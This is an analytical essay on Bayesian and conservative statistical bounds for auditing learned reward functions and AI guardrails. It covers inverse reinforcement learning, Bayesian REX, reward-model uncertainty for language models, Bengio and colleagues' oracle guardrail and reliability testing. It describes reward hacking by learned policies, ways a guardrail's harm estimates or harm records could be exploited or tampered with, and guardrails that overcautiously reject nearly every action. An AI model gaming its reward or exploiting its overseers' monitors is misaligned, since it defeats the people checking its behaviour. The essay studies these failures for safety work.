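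### From sampled rewards to a bound

Brown and Niekum test a policy by computing how far it falls short of the best policy for each sampled reward. They sort the 495 losses and take the one that 95% of the samples don't exceed. This is the 95% Value at Risk, a term from finance. If the samples represented the posterior perfectly, the true loss would have a 95% posterior probability of being no higher than this value.

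Since a finite sample only approximates the posterior, they go slightly further up the list. For N samples and a quantile α, they take the loss at position

N × α + 1.645 × √(N × α × (1 − α)) − ½,

rounded up. With 495 samples and α = 0.95, this moves the bound from the 471st loss to the 478th.

The "95% confidence" in the published bounds covers only the sampling error that those seven places allow for. It is confidence that the reported number is at least as high as the posterior's true 95% quantile. With a hundred times as many samples, the adjustment would shrink to less than 0.2% of the list. But more samples would not correct a posterior that comes from a wrong prior or a wrong model of the demonstrator.

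On the 200 grid worlds, where no loss can exceed 10, the average bound fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The bound was true in 98% of trials. A stricter version, with α = 0.99, gave 1.14 after one demonstration and was true every time. (Brown and Niekum's text calls these figures bound errors, meaning the bound minus the true loss, while their table labels them as bounds. If the text is right, the bounds themselves were higher by the average true loss.)

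The driving task had no true reward to compare with, so it tested only the ranking of policies. The credible bounds from a single 100-step demonstration were 0.85 for the policy that avoids collisions, 1.09 for the one that ignores other cars and 2.44 for the one that tries to hit them. This order is correct, whereas the worst-case calculation ranked the safe policy last. The posterior gives little weight to the lane rewards that caused that error.

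The values of the bounds are less reassuring than the ranking they produce. The policy that ignores other cars often hits them, yet its bound is only 0.24 above that of the safe policy. An auditor who accepted any policy with a bound below 1.2 would approve both.

Developers can also use the bound to choose a policy. Brown and Niekum gave a learner one demonstration on a small board of white and red squares. The demonstration showed that red was worse than white, but not by how much. Under the most likely reward, red was only slightly worse, and the best policy for that reward crossed red squares. They then changed the policy one square at a time, always choosing the change that most lowered the 99% Value at Risk, until no change lowered it further. The final policy avoided every red square.

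### Why the bound was true in 98% of trials

The grid experiment was close to a best case for the method. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior over a set of rewards and drew each world's true reward at random from that same set. They generated perfect demonstrations and set c to 100, which models the demonstrator as nearly perfect.

Under these conditions, theory predicts the coverage. If the true reward comes from the prior and the demonstrations come from the choice model, then among all the occasions on which a given set of demonstrations arises, the true rewards are distributed as the posterior for those demonstrations. A bound with 95% posterior probability is therefore true on 95% of those occasions. This holds for every set of demonstrations, so it also holds overall. The experiment was a useful check on the sampling and the approximations, but it could not reveal a bad prior.

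This coverage is also an average over reward functions. If 2% of the random worlds had contained terrain with an especially large penalty, the bound could have failed in all of them and still held in 98% of trials.

The uniform prior makes it very unlikely that one feature dominates the reward. With eight features, the probability that one of them carries at least 90% of the total weight, or nine times as much as all the others together, is 8 × 0.1⁷, which is less than one in a million. For the hospital robot, dropping the patient might well matter that much. Enough demonstrations could overcome the prior, but the bound is appealing because it needs only a few.

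The accuracy of the bounds also depends on the policy being evaluated. In another experiment, Brown and Niekum took the best policy under the true reward and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 squares. After one demonstration, the 90% and 95% bounds became less accurate as the number of changes grew, and only the 99% bound stayed accurate. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even with 64 changes. The coverage argument doesn't apply here because it requires that the policy depend on the true reward only through the demonstrations. These policies were deliberately made worse under the true reward, and the posterior didn't account for that.

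### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Brown and Niekum also generated demonstrations in which the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. The bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case ones for c above 1 and up to 10, but they often fell below the true loss at c = 50. Earlier work with expert demonstrators had used values of c from 25 to 500.

The failure occurs because the softmax model assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. A demonstrator who picks at random among four actions 20% of the time takes any particular wrong action about 5% of the time, however bad it is. Under the model with c = 50, an action that is worse than the best one by 0.1 is less than 1% as likely, and an action that is worse by 0.5 is about 70 billion times less likely. When the record contains such an action, the rewards that fit best are those under which it was hardly a mistake.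 The posterior then concentrates on rewards that understate how bad the wrong actions are, so the bound is too low. A lower c reduces the problem, but no value of c matches a demonstrator who makes serious and minor mistakes equally often.

Extra data can make this kind of error worse. Suppose nurses can lift a patient slowly or fast. Slow lifts are better by 0.5 under the true reward, but nurses lift fast 60% of the time because they are in a hurry. The softmax model doesn't account for hurry, so the inferred reward favors fast lifts. With a flat prior on the difference in reward, the posterior probability that slow is better is about 2% after 100 lifts and less than one in a billion after 1,000. In both cases, the 95% credible bound on the loss of a robot that always lifts fast is zero, but the robot's true loss is 0.5 per lift.

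Real demonstrators depart from the standard models in systematic ways. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that these models are wrong in most applications. For example, most methods assume that people discount each further step of delay by the same factor, but psychologists find that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Most methods also assume that people are indifferent to risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model of choice produced large errors in the inferred reward and a better model reduced them. Researchers have also tried to learn the model of choice from data, but found significant practical difficulties.

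### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even with a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses, some reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour. The demonstrations multiply the prior weights of these reward functions by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights never changes.

Suppose a nurse has to move patients and can either lift alone or wait for a colleague. In this ward, 90% of solo lifts are safe and the rest end in a drop. Consider two possible rewards:

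- The speed reward gives 0.9 for any solo lift, whether or not the patient falls.
- The safety reward gives 1 for a safe solo lift and 0 for a drop.

Both rewards give 0.7 for waiting and an average of 0.9 for a solo lift, so at c = 10 the softmax model predicts under either one that the nurse lifts alone 88% of the time. If the prior gives the safety reward a weight of 4%, its posterior weight is therefore still 4% after a million demonstrations.

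In this ward, the ambiguity does no harm, because lifting alone is the best policy under both rewards. But suppose a developer wants to use the same policy in a ward with heavier patients, where only half of solo lifts are safe. A solo lift is still worth 0.9 under the speed reward but only 0.5 under the safety reward, so lifting alone has a loss of 0 under the speed reward and 0.2 under the safety reward. The 95% credible bound on the loss is 0 if the prior weight of the safety reward is 4% and 0.2 if it is 6%, and no record from the first ward could show which prior was better.

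Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards the softmax model can't distinguish. These rewards differ only by two kinds of change. The first moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, as in the nurse example. The second adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it, suitably discounted, on leaving. Neither affects how the reward ranks policies in the original environment, so Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity is not a problem there, provided the demonstrator follows the softmax model.

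But Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics change, even slightly, some rewards that were indistinguishable in the first environment are as far apart as possible in the second. A third reward for the nurse shows how. It gives 0 for a safe solo lift and 9 for a drop, so a solo lift is again worth 0.9 on average in the first ward, but 4.5 in the second. A robot trained on this reward would seek out the most dangerous lifts.

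A sensible prior gives such a reward almost no weight, but the demonstrations do nothing to rule it out. Restricting the reward to a few chosen features also excludes alternatives through the prior. On Brown and Niekum's grids, the reward depends only on the terrain under the learner, so most of these alternatives have a prior weight of zero.

### Preferences and irrationality

The softmax model also assumes a particular rule for how the demonstrator turns preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule, biases included, that turns any reward function into behaviour. Observers see only the behaviour and must infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

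Without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot identify both a person's reward function and their planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward. Suppose a nurse always lifts slowly. The nurse may prefer slow lifts and choose the best action, or prefer fast lifts and always choose the worst. Both pairs of reward function and planner predict a slow lift every time, so if their prior probabilities are 99% and 1%, their posterior probabilities are the same. For a robot that lifts slowly, with a loss of 0 under the first pair and 1 under the second, the 95% credible bound is 0 and the 99.5% bound is 1.

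Without a prior, an auditor cannot get a useful worst-case bound either. A robot that always lifts slowly could have a loss of 1, and so could one that always lifts fast. Choosing the speed by coin flip guarantees a loss of 0.5, which is the best possible guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that every policy has, under some reward, a loss of at least half the largest possible. Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem by comparing the robot with the demonstrator, but they had to assume separately that the demonstrator was good.

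Simplicity does not rule out a planner that always chooses the worst action, even though such a planner seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two negations, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the original. Some useless pairs are among the simplest of all, such as a planner that maximises immediate reward combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do and 0 for anything else. A realistic description of a person has to state how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last step with informal arguments, not a proof.

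Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the useless pairs fit the person's behaviour everywhere. In the example of the nurse in two wards, by contrast, watching the nurse in the second ward would have distinguished the speed reward from the safety reward. Asking people what they want doesn't help either, since an answer is also behaviour, and someone has to assume that it is sincere and well informed.

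The result is a reason to state assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann write that it is "no reason for despair". People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The softmax model is one such assumption, though a crude one. In a safety case, the model of human choice needs support from evidence outside the demonstrations, because the reversed model fits the demonstrations equally well.

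### Bayesian REX: a posterior for Atari games

Brown and Niekum's method has to find the best policy for every reward it tries, which is practical on a small board but not in a video game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with Bayesian REX, which learns from rankings of demonstrations instead of single actions. Its likelihood applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total rewards of two recorded games, with an extra factor in the role of c. Computing it requires only adding up the reward along each recording.

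They also train a neural network to summarise each screen of the game in 64 numbers, and then freeze it. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and only the weights are uncertain. They total each number over each demonstration in advance, so testing a new set of weights takes a few multiplications. For 12 ranked demonstrations, which form 66 pairs, a laptop drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours of training on a powerful graphics processor to draw a single sample.

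The frozen features also mean that evaluating a policy takes little computation, because developers estimate its 64 feature counts only once and then multiply them by each sampled list of weights to get a value. The 5th percentile of these values is a 95% credible lower limit on the policy's value. Bounding policy loss instead would again require finding the best policy for each sampled reward.

In the game Beam Rider, where the player shoots aliens, Brown and colleagues compared four partly trained policies with one that does nothing. The do-nothing policy scores no points but survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps. Most of the better demonstrations had lasted longer, so the learned reward might have favoured survival for its own sake. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play to destroy bricks, a do-nothing policy never releases the ball. For Breakout, they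 also included a strong policy trained on the most probable reward. The table shows some of the results, with predicted values in arbitrary units that are not comparable between games.

| Game and policy | True score | Average predicted value | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of the four | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider, do nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557 |
| Breakout, best of the four | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
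| Breakout, do nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, strong policy | 401 | 98.2 | −370 |

In Beam Rider, the average prediction favoured the do-nothing policy, but the lower limit exposed it as reward hacking, meaning that it scored well on the learned reward without doing what people wanted. This success is partly due to the length of the game, because a small uncertainty about the reward per step adds up over 100,000 steps.

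In Breakout, the lower limit ranked the do-nothing policy far above the strong one and slightly above the weakest of the four partly trained policies, even though that weakest policy scored some points. The posterior was very uncertain about the strong policy because that policy reached bricks that no demonstration had reached. A low limit can therefore mean either that a policy is exploiting the reward or that it is better than anything in the data. Brown and colleagues then ranked one game by the strong policy above all the demonstrations and one do-nothing game below them. This changed the limits to 289 for the strong policy and −13.5 for the do-nothing policy. The posterior was useful for deciding which games a person should look at, but the person had to rank them.

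The lower limits have no fixed relation to the game score, and Brown and colleagues did not measure how often they held. Their posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the 64 features. If the frozen network's features omit something that matters, every sampled reward omits it too, and the samples can agree closely on a wrong value. The method also uses the rankings twice, first to help train the features and then to weight the rewards, which tends to make the posterior too narrow.

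### Bayesian reward models for language models

Most Bayesian reward models for language models take the shortcut of putting a posterior on only a small part of the model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), for example, freezes a language model and puts a posterior on only about 512 weights at its end. It uses the Laplace approximation instead of sampling, which means it finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution around them that is narrow where the posterior falls off steeply. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that applied the approximation to low-rank adapters, so that the uncertainty extends to changes inside the network. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the final weights and the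 representation of each answer as random, to separate uncertainty about the reward from disagreement among the people who supplied the comparisons.

A posterior is useful for safety only if its uncertainty is realistic. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that developers typically record the same label whether 51% or 99% of annotators prefer an answer, and that models trained on such labels tend to be badly calibrated. The paper recommends keeping the annotators' degree of confidence and training with a score that rewards accurate probabilities.

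*RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. One uses a Bayesian final layer with the Laplace approximation. The other three measure disagreement among several small networks, among several adapters, or among copies of one model with random parts switched off. Each method gives a range of plausible rewards for each answer, and these ranges imply upper and lower bounds on the probability that people prefer one answer to another.

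The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one training set. Whether the underlying model had already been trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models were more overconfident than smaller ones, which were slightly overconfident when they made firm predictions.

The measured calibration looks good, with an average error below 0.1 for predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for their limits. But the second figure is easy to achieve, because it is calculated by grouping predictions with similar limits and counting only how far the average limit lies on the wrong side of the observed frequency. A model that always gave limits of 0 and 100% would have no error by this measure. *RewardUQ* compares the methods using a separate score that rewards firm, correct predictions. Both calibration errors are averages over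 a fixed set of comparisons, so they concern quantity (a). *RewardUQ* did not test the methods while a policy was training on the reward.

The width of the Bayesian ranges also depends on choices unrelated to Bayes' rule. To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves out a factor that measures how informative each comparison is. This factor is at most a quarter, so omitting it at least halves the stated uncertainty wherever the data outweigh the prior. Developers then rescale the uncertainty, which can compensate, but the resulting range is no longer a credible interval with a known probability.

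Non-identifiability also affects uncertainty estimates from ensembles. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward, so ensemble members can agree on every comparison while their scores differ by large constants. These differences would inflate the measured uncertainty without reflecting any disagreement about preferences. *RewardUQ* adds a training term that pulls all rewards towards zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

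In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) propose a posterior over rewards as an auditing tool. They trained language models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, then tried to recover that reward by comparing each trained model's answers with the original model's. The inferred reward is linear in frozen features, with a normal prior on the weights. It picked the right answer in 75.2% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion.

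The reported calibration is hard to interpret. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Every wrong pick contributes at least 0.25, so the smaller model, which is wrong on 24.8% of pairs, must have a Brier score of at least 0.062. Its published score is 0.053, so the error rate and the Brier score can't describe the same predictions and labels.

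Bou and colleagues update the posterior in five rounds and treat its narrowing as evidence that the ambiguity is going away. The posterior after five rounds was much narrower than one from a single round, with almost the same accuracy. But Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If the single round used all the data, the extra narrowness came from the approximation. If it used less, the additional data would narrow the posterior even if the model were wrong, as in the example of the hurried nurses.

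They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of an answer's reward and the answer's distance from the training data. A high correlation is expected, because for a linear reward with frozen features the variance is a kind of squared distance in feature space. A more informative test added irrelevant keywords to prompts. When an answer to one of these prompts was paired with an ordinary answer, its reward variance was higher about 87% of the time, compared with about 57% for the toxicity classifier's score.

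The strongest evidence comes from training new policies on the inferred reward. A policy trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and were about as non-toxic as a policy trained on the classifier. An auditor of a real system couldn't run this comparison, because the true reward would be unknown.

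Neither *RewardUQ* nor Bou and colleagues compute a credible bound on policy loss. With frozen features, computing a language model's value under thousands of sampled rewards, as Bayesian REX does for Atari, would take little compute. But policy loss also depends on the best achievable value under each sampled reward, and finding that would mean training a new language model for every sample.

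## Bayesian bounds that do not need a fully correct prior

In the nurse example, the credible bound on loss depended on whether one reward function had a prior weight of 4% or 6%, and no record from that ward could settle which was right. Some methods make a bound depend less on such numbers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the worst prediction among all hypotheses that are still plausible, so they need only a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. In conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability engineers developed for systems such as reactor protection software, the assessor states one or two beliefs and then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with them.

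### The worst of the plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues want to build a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if harm is too likely. The probability of harm depends on how the world works, which nobody knows for certain, so they start with a list of theories. Each theory gives a probability for every possible observation and a probability of harm for every possible action. Each also starts with a prior weight, which changes as data arrive.

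The usual Bayesian calculation averages the probability of harm over the theories. If one theory with a weight of 1% predicts certain harm and the others predict none, the average is 1%, even though harm is certain if that theory is true. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory whose posterior weight is above a threshold α. Without the threshold, this bound would be safe but useless, because some theory will predict disaster for almost any action. The bound holds as long as the true theory's weight is above α, and they prove that it probably is.

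The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. W rises when the data are misleading. Suppose a coin is fair, a rival theory gives it an 80% chance of heads, and both theories start with a weight of one half, so W is 2. After heads, the weight of the true theory falls to 0.5/1.3 and W rises to 2.6. After tails, the weight rises to 0.5/0.7 and W falls to 1.4. Both outcomes are equally likely because the coin is fair, so the average of W after the flip is still 2.

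The same is true for any set of theories. W equals 1 plus the sum, over all rivals, of the rival's weight divided by the truth's weight. An observation z multiplies each of these ratios by P_rival(z)/P_true(z). To average this factor, we weight each observation by its true probability, P_true(z), which cancels the denominator. The average is therefore the sum of P_rival(z) over the observations that can occur, which is at most 1. So none of the ratios increases on average, and neither does W. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

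Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The gambler in the betting method for held-out tests faces the same limit. When W grows by a factor of 1/δ, the posterior weight of the truth has fallen to δ times its prior weight. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, this weight never falls below δ times its prior value, however much data arrives.

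If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the truth, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory with posterior weight of at least α.

This holds for all actions and at all times at once. It doesn't require i.i.d. data, because each theory can let its next prediction depend on everything that has happened so far. That matters for an AI system whose own actions determine what it observes. (Bengio and colleagues actually use a slightly larger set. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it.)

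### Where the prior still enters

The guarantee depends on the prior only through the weight it gives the true theory, though how it divides the remaining weight affects how cautious the guardrail is. The same argument works for any quantity the theories predict, including policy loss. In the nurse example, suppose the safety reward is true and has a prior weight of at least 4%. With δ at 5%, the threshold must be below 0.2%. Both rewards then stay on the list, and the bound on loss is 0.2 whether the safety reward's weight is 4% or 6%.

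Someone still has to justify a lower limit on the weight of the truth, and detailed theories tend to have tiny weights. If the prior favours short descriptions, as in the PAC-Bayes work on compressed models, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 2^(−1,000). The threshold then has to be about 5 × 10^(−303). Even a threshold this low can exclude rivals. If each observation favours the truth over a rival by a typical factor of 1.1, a rival that started with the same weight drops below the threshold after about 7,300 observations. But a rival that predicts the same observations as the truth never drops below it, so its prediction of harm always counts.

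If the true theory isn't on the list, there is no guarantee. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories in which the coin is biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

A better proof cannot raise the threshold in general either. Suppose there are only two theories, and the first observation is a 1 with probability 5% under the true theory and with certainty under the other. Suppose also that the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the true theory starts with a small weight, then 5% of the time its weight falls to about a twentieth of its starting value, and later data cannot restore it.

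For i.i.d. data and theories that all make different predictions, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound. They multiply each theory's posterior weight by its predicted probability of harm and choose the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory predicts. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so an auditor couldn't use it as a certificate at any particular moment.

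### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the 10 arms had a list of 10 zeros and ones that the agent could see. An arm's average reward was the number of positions where both its list and a second, hidden list had a 1. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if a single reward exceeded a fixed limit, which made the bandit explode. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, so its aim conflicted with safety because those arms were more likely to exceed the limit.

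The agent gave equal prior weight to each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists, so a 95% guarantee needs a threshold below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The theorem gives no guarantee for thresholds above about 0.001.

The experimenters ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail. At very low thresholds, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a threshold close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it performed much like the ordinary Bayesian guardrail, which averages over the theories, and was sometimes better and sometimes worse. A guardrail that knew the hidden list had almost no deaths when the permitted risk per action was small enough. (Even that guardrail had many deaths when it permitted a 10% risk per action, because 25 such risks add up to a 93% chance of an explosion.)

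Much of this caution comes from the agent's initial uncertainty. Before the first action, all 1,024 lists are equally plausible, including the one with a 1 in every position. The explosion limit is about 4.1, so under that list a typical arm with five 1s explodes about four times in five. If the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends and the agent never gets the data that would rule out that list. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would provide evidence without the risk. They leave open how to limit overcaution in general.

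A separate test without rejections measured how often the bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger thresholds, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 50%, the guardrail with a large threshold usually underestimated the danger. An auditor who saw only the overall success rate would miss that the bound held mainly for the less dangerous actions, where a guardrail matters least.

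The experiment had only 1,024 theories, so it was possible to check all of them at every step. A realistic system would require searching an enormous space for a theory that is plausible and predicts harm. Ordinary sampling from the posterior isn't enough, because it can miss theories with low weight. Brown and Niekum's 495 sampled rewards, for instance, would almost certainly not include a reward with a posterior weight of 0.00005. A neural network could estimate the weights, but its errors would need their own safety margin, and the system that proposes the actions might learn to find those errors.

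### When the record of harm is wrong

The guarantee also assumes that the data about harm are accurate. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when harm is recorded that otherwise agrees with it. While harm is recorded correctly, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the recording fails, the data match the theory of recorded harm, and the true theory loses weight, perhaps dramatically.

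Suppose a hospital robot learns about harm from incident reports, and staff don't report bruises. A theory in which bruises are harmless then predicts the reports better than the true theory does. More reports would only make the robot more confident in the wrong theory.

A low threshold partly defends against deliberate tampering. As long as the record has never failed, both theories probably remain above the threshold. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But this protection ends once the record has failed, and does not help if the record was incomplete from the start.

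In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail that trains a predictor to approximate the full Bayesian posterior and blocks actions the predictor considers too dangerous. They prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both quantities should be small. However, the theorem measures danger by the posterior rather than by what would really happen, so the guarantee again depends on the whole prior. The paper leaves open whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

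### The least favourable prior that fits a belief

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with a single unknown number, the system's failure rate, rather than with theories of the world. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011, according to Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). To give a full prior, an assessor would have to say how probable every possible failure rate is, which hardly anyone could justify. The assessor may be able to defend a weaker statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the reliability claim after testing.

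Suppose the claim is that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the system passes n independent tests without a failure. The assessor puts 90% prior probability on rates of 1 in 10,000 or less. The passed tests support the claim least if all of that 90% is at exactly 1 in 10,000, because systems with lower failure rates would be more likely to pass. The remaining 10% reduces confidence most if it is just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but the system has the best chance of passing anyway. The prior that gives the least confidence in the claim therefore puts all its weight on these two rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove this for a more general case that also allows failures.

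With θ for the strength of the belief, Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim:

θ × 0.9999^n / [θ × 0.9999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.999^n].

For 95% confidence, the odds of the good part of the prior against the bad part have to reach 19 to 1. A 90% belief starts at 9 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 2.11. Each clean test multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so it takes 830 tests. The table compares different beliefs with the classical method, which uses no prior. The last column shows how often a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all the tests.

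| Belief that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 44% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 4% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 0.3% |
| None (classical method) | 2,995 | 5% |

The method needs fewer tests than the classical one if the assessor's belief is stronger than about 56%. With a weaker belief it needs more, because the assessor is in effect saying that the system could well be bad.

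The 44% shows that most of the assessor's confidence comes from their prior belief. An assessor who is 90% sure of 1 in 10,000 is already at least 90% sure of 1 in 1,000, and the 830 tests only raise that to 95%. If 900 of 1,000 systems fail once in 10,000 uses and the other 100 fail once in 1,000, about 828 of the good systems and 44 of the bad ones pass 830 tests. About 5% of those that pass are then bad, which matches the 95% confidence. But if only half of the systems are good, 32% of those that pass are bad. The assessor doesn't have to specify the rest of the prior, but the bound still depends on their 90% belief being true.

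The belief also limits what testing can show. No number of failure-free tests can support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000, because the worst prior puts no weight on such rates. Claims only slightly weaker than the belief still need many tests. With a 90% belief, the method needs fewer tests than the classical one only when the claimed rate is at least a third above the believed rate.

A prior that is worst for one claim may be too favourable for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst prior for a different question, the probability that the system will complete a given number of future uses without failing. They call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute". For example, after 100 clean tests and with the same 90% belief, the two-point prior in the calculation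 above gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 5,470. The worst prior for the expected rate assigns its bad systems a failure rate of about 1 in 100 and gives an expected rate of 1 in 2,040. An auditor who reused the earlier prior here would understate the worst-case expected rate by a factor of 2.7.

### Miles without a fatality

Self-driving cars are the best-known application. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the classical result that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does at least as well. In *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report behind such figures, Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety, and that test-driving alone was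 therefore insufficient.

Zhao and colleagues applied the conservative method to the same claim. They assumed that the developers aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. An assessor who is 90% sure that the developers succeeded needs 69 million fatality-free miles, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

Before a car has driven on public roads, an assessor would need strong grounds to be 90% sure that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a belief on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify without verifying the neural networks. The record of similar systems could then show how often such verification has been right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify beliefs this strong.

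A new version of the software needs a new argument. Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second version is no worse, the second version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first version did, because the assessor's direct belief about the target applied only to the first version.

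More clean miles with the first version can even lower confidence in the second. The worst prior includes a case in which the first version is nearly perfect and the second is just bad enough to make the claim false. Each clean mile with the first version makes this case more probable relative to the others. The same problem would arise for a language model that developers retrain every few weeks.

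### Doubts about the tests

The calculations so far assume that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor doubt this by allowing that failures may tend to follow failures, and successes to follow successes. They found that a long record without failures can then eventually reduce confidence in the system. An unreliable system could produce such a record if the tests were too easy or the checking procedure missed failures, and these explanations become more plausible as the run gets longer.

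In the reactor example, an assessor is 70% sure that the protection software has no faults. Failure-free tests then can't undermine confidence, but they can raise it only up to a limit. If the assessor assigns a 10% probability to this kind of dependence, confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 can never exceed 87.5%. To reach 95%, the assessor must put that probability below about 3.7% before testing starts. Evidence that the tests are realistic may therefore be more useful than additional tests.

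### What one failure does

The assumptions matter much more once a test fails. In the example with the 90% belief, if one test fails, the worst prior puts the good systems at the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible, because a failure is least likely there. If that rate is 1 in a million, the total number of tests needed for 95% confidence rises from 830 to about 7,660. If it is 1 in a billion, the total is about 14,560. If it is zero, the failure rules out all the good systems, so confidence falls to zero and stays there however many later tests pass. The classical method needs about 4,740 tests after one failure.

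The assumed lowest rate made no difference while the record contained no failures. An auditor should therefore ask for that rate before testing starts, when nobody knows whether it will matter.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a related problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Operating records often show that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Their example is a monitor that can fail either by intervening unnecessarily in a car's planned movement or by allowing a dangerous one.

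The missing detail about failure types doesn't matter if there are no failures. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type may need about 1,000 times as many further failure-free decisions as an assessor who doesn't, even if both hold similar beliefs and use the conservative method. In the most extreme case plotted, the assessor who knows the type needs about 10 trillion. If that assessor thinks it possible that good monitors never make that type of error, no amount of further testing restores any confidence.

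The assessor with the less detailed record is more confident because the method is conservative only relative to the evidence it uses. If the assessor knows a failure's type, the worst prior can make that type extremely rare among good monitors, so the failure counts heavily against the monitor being good. The prior can't do this when the type is unknown. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the lowest confidence. Their analysis covers missing types but not wrong labels, so a failure recorded as a success would still be a problem.

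### What would count as a failure of a learned objective

To apply these bounds to a learned objective, developers need to define failure as a yes-or-no outcome before testing. They could count every disagreement between the reward model and a person as a failure, but noisy labels alone would keep them from showing a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000. They could instead count answers that a learned cost model flags, but the bound would again apply only to the learned score.

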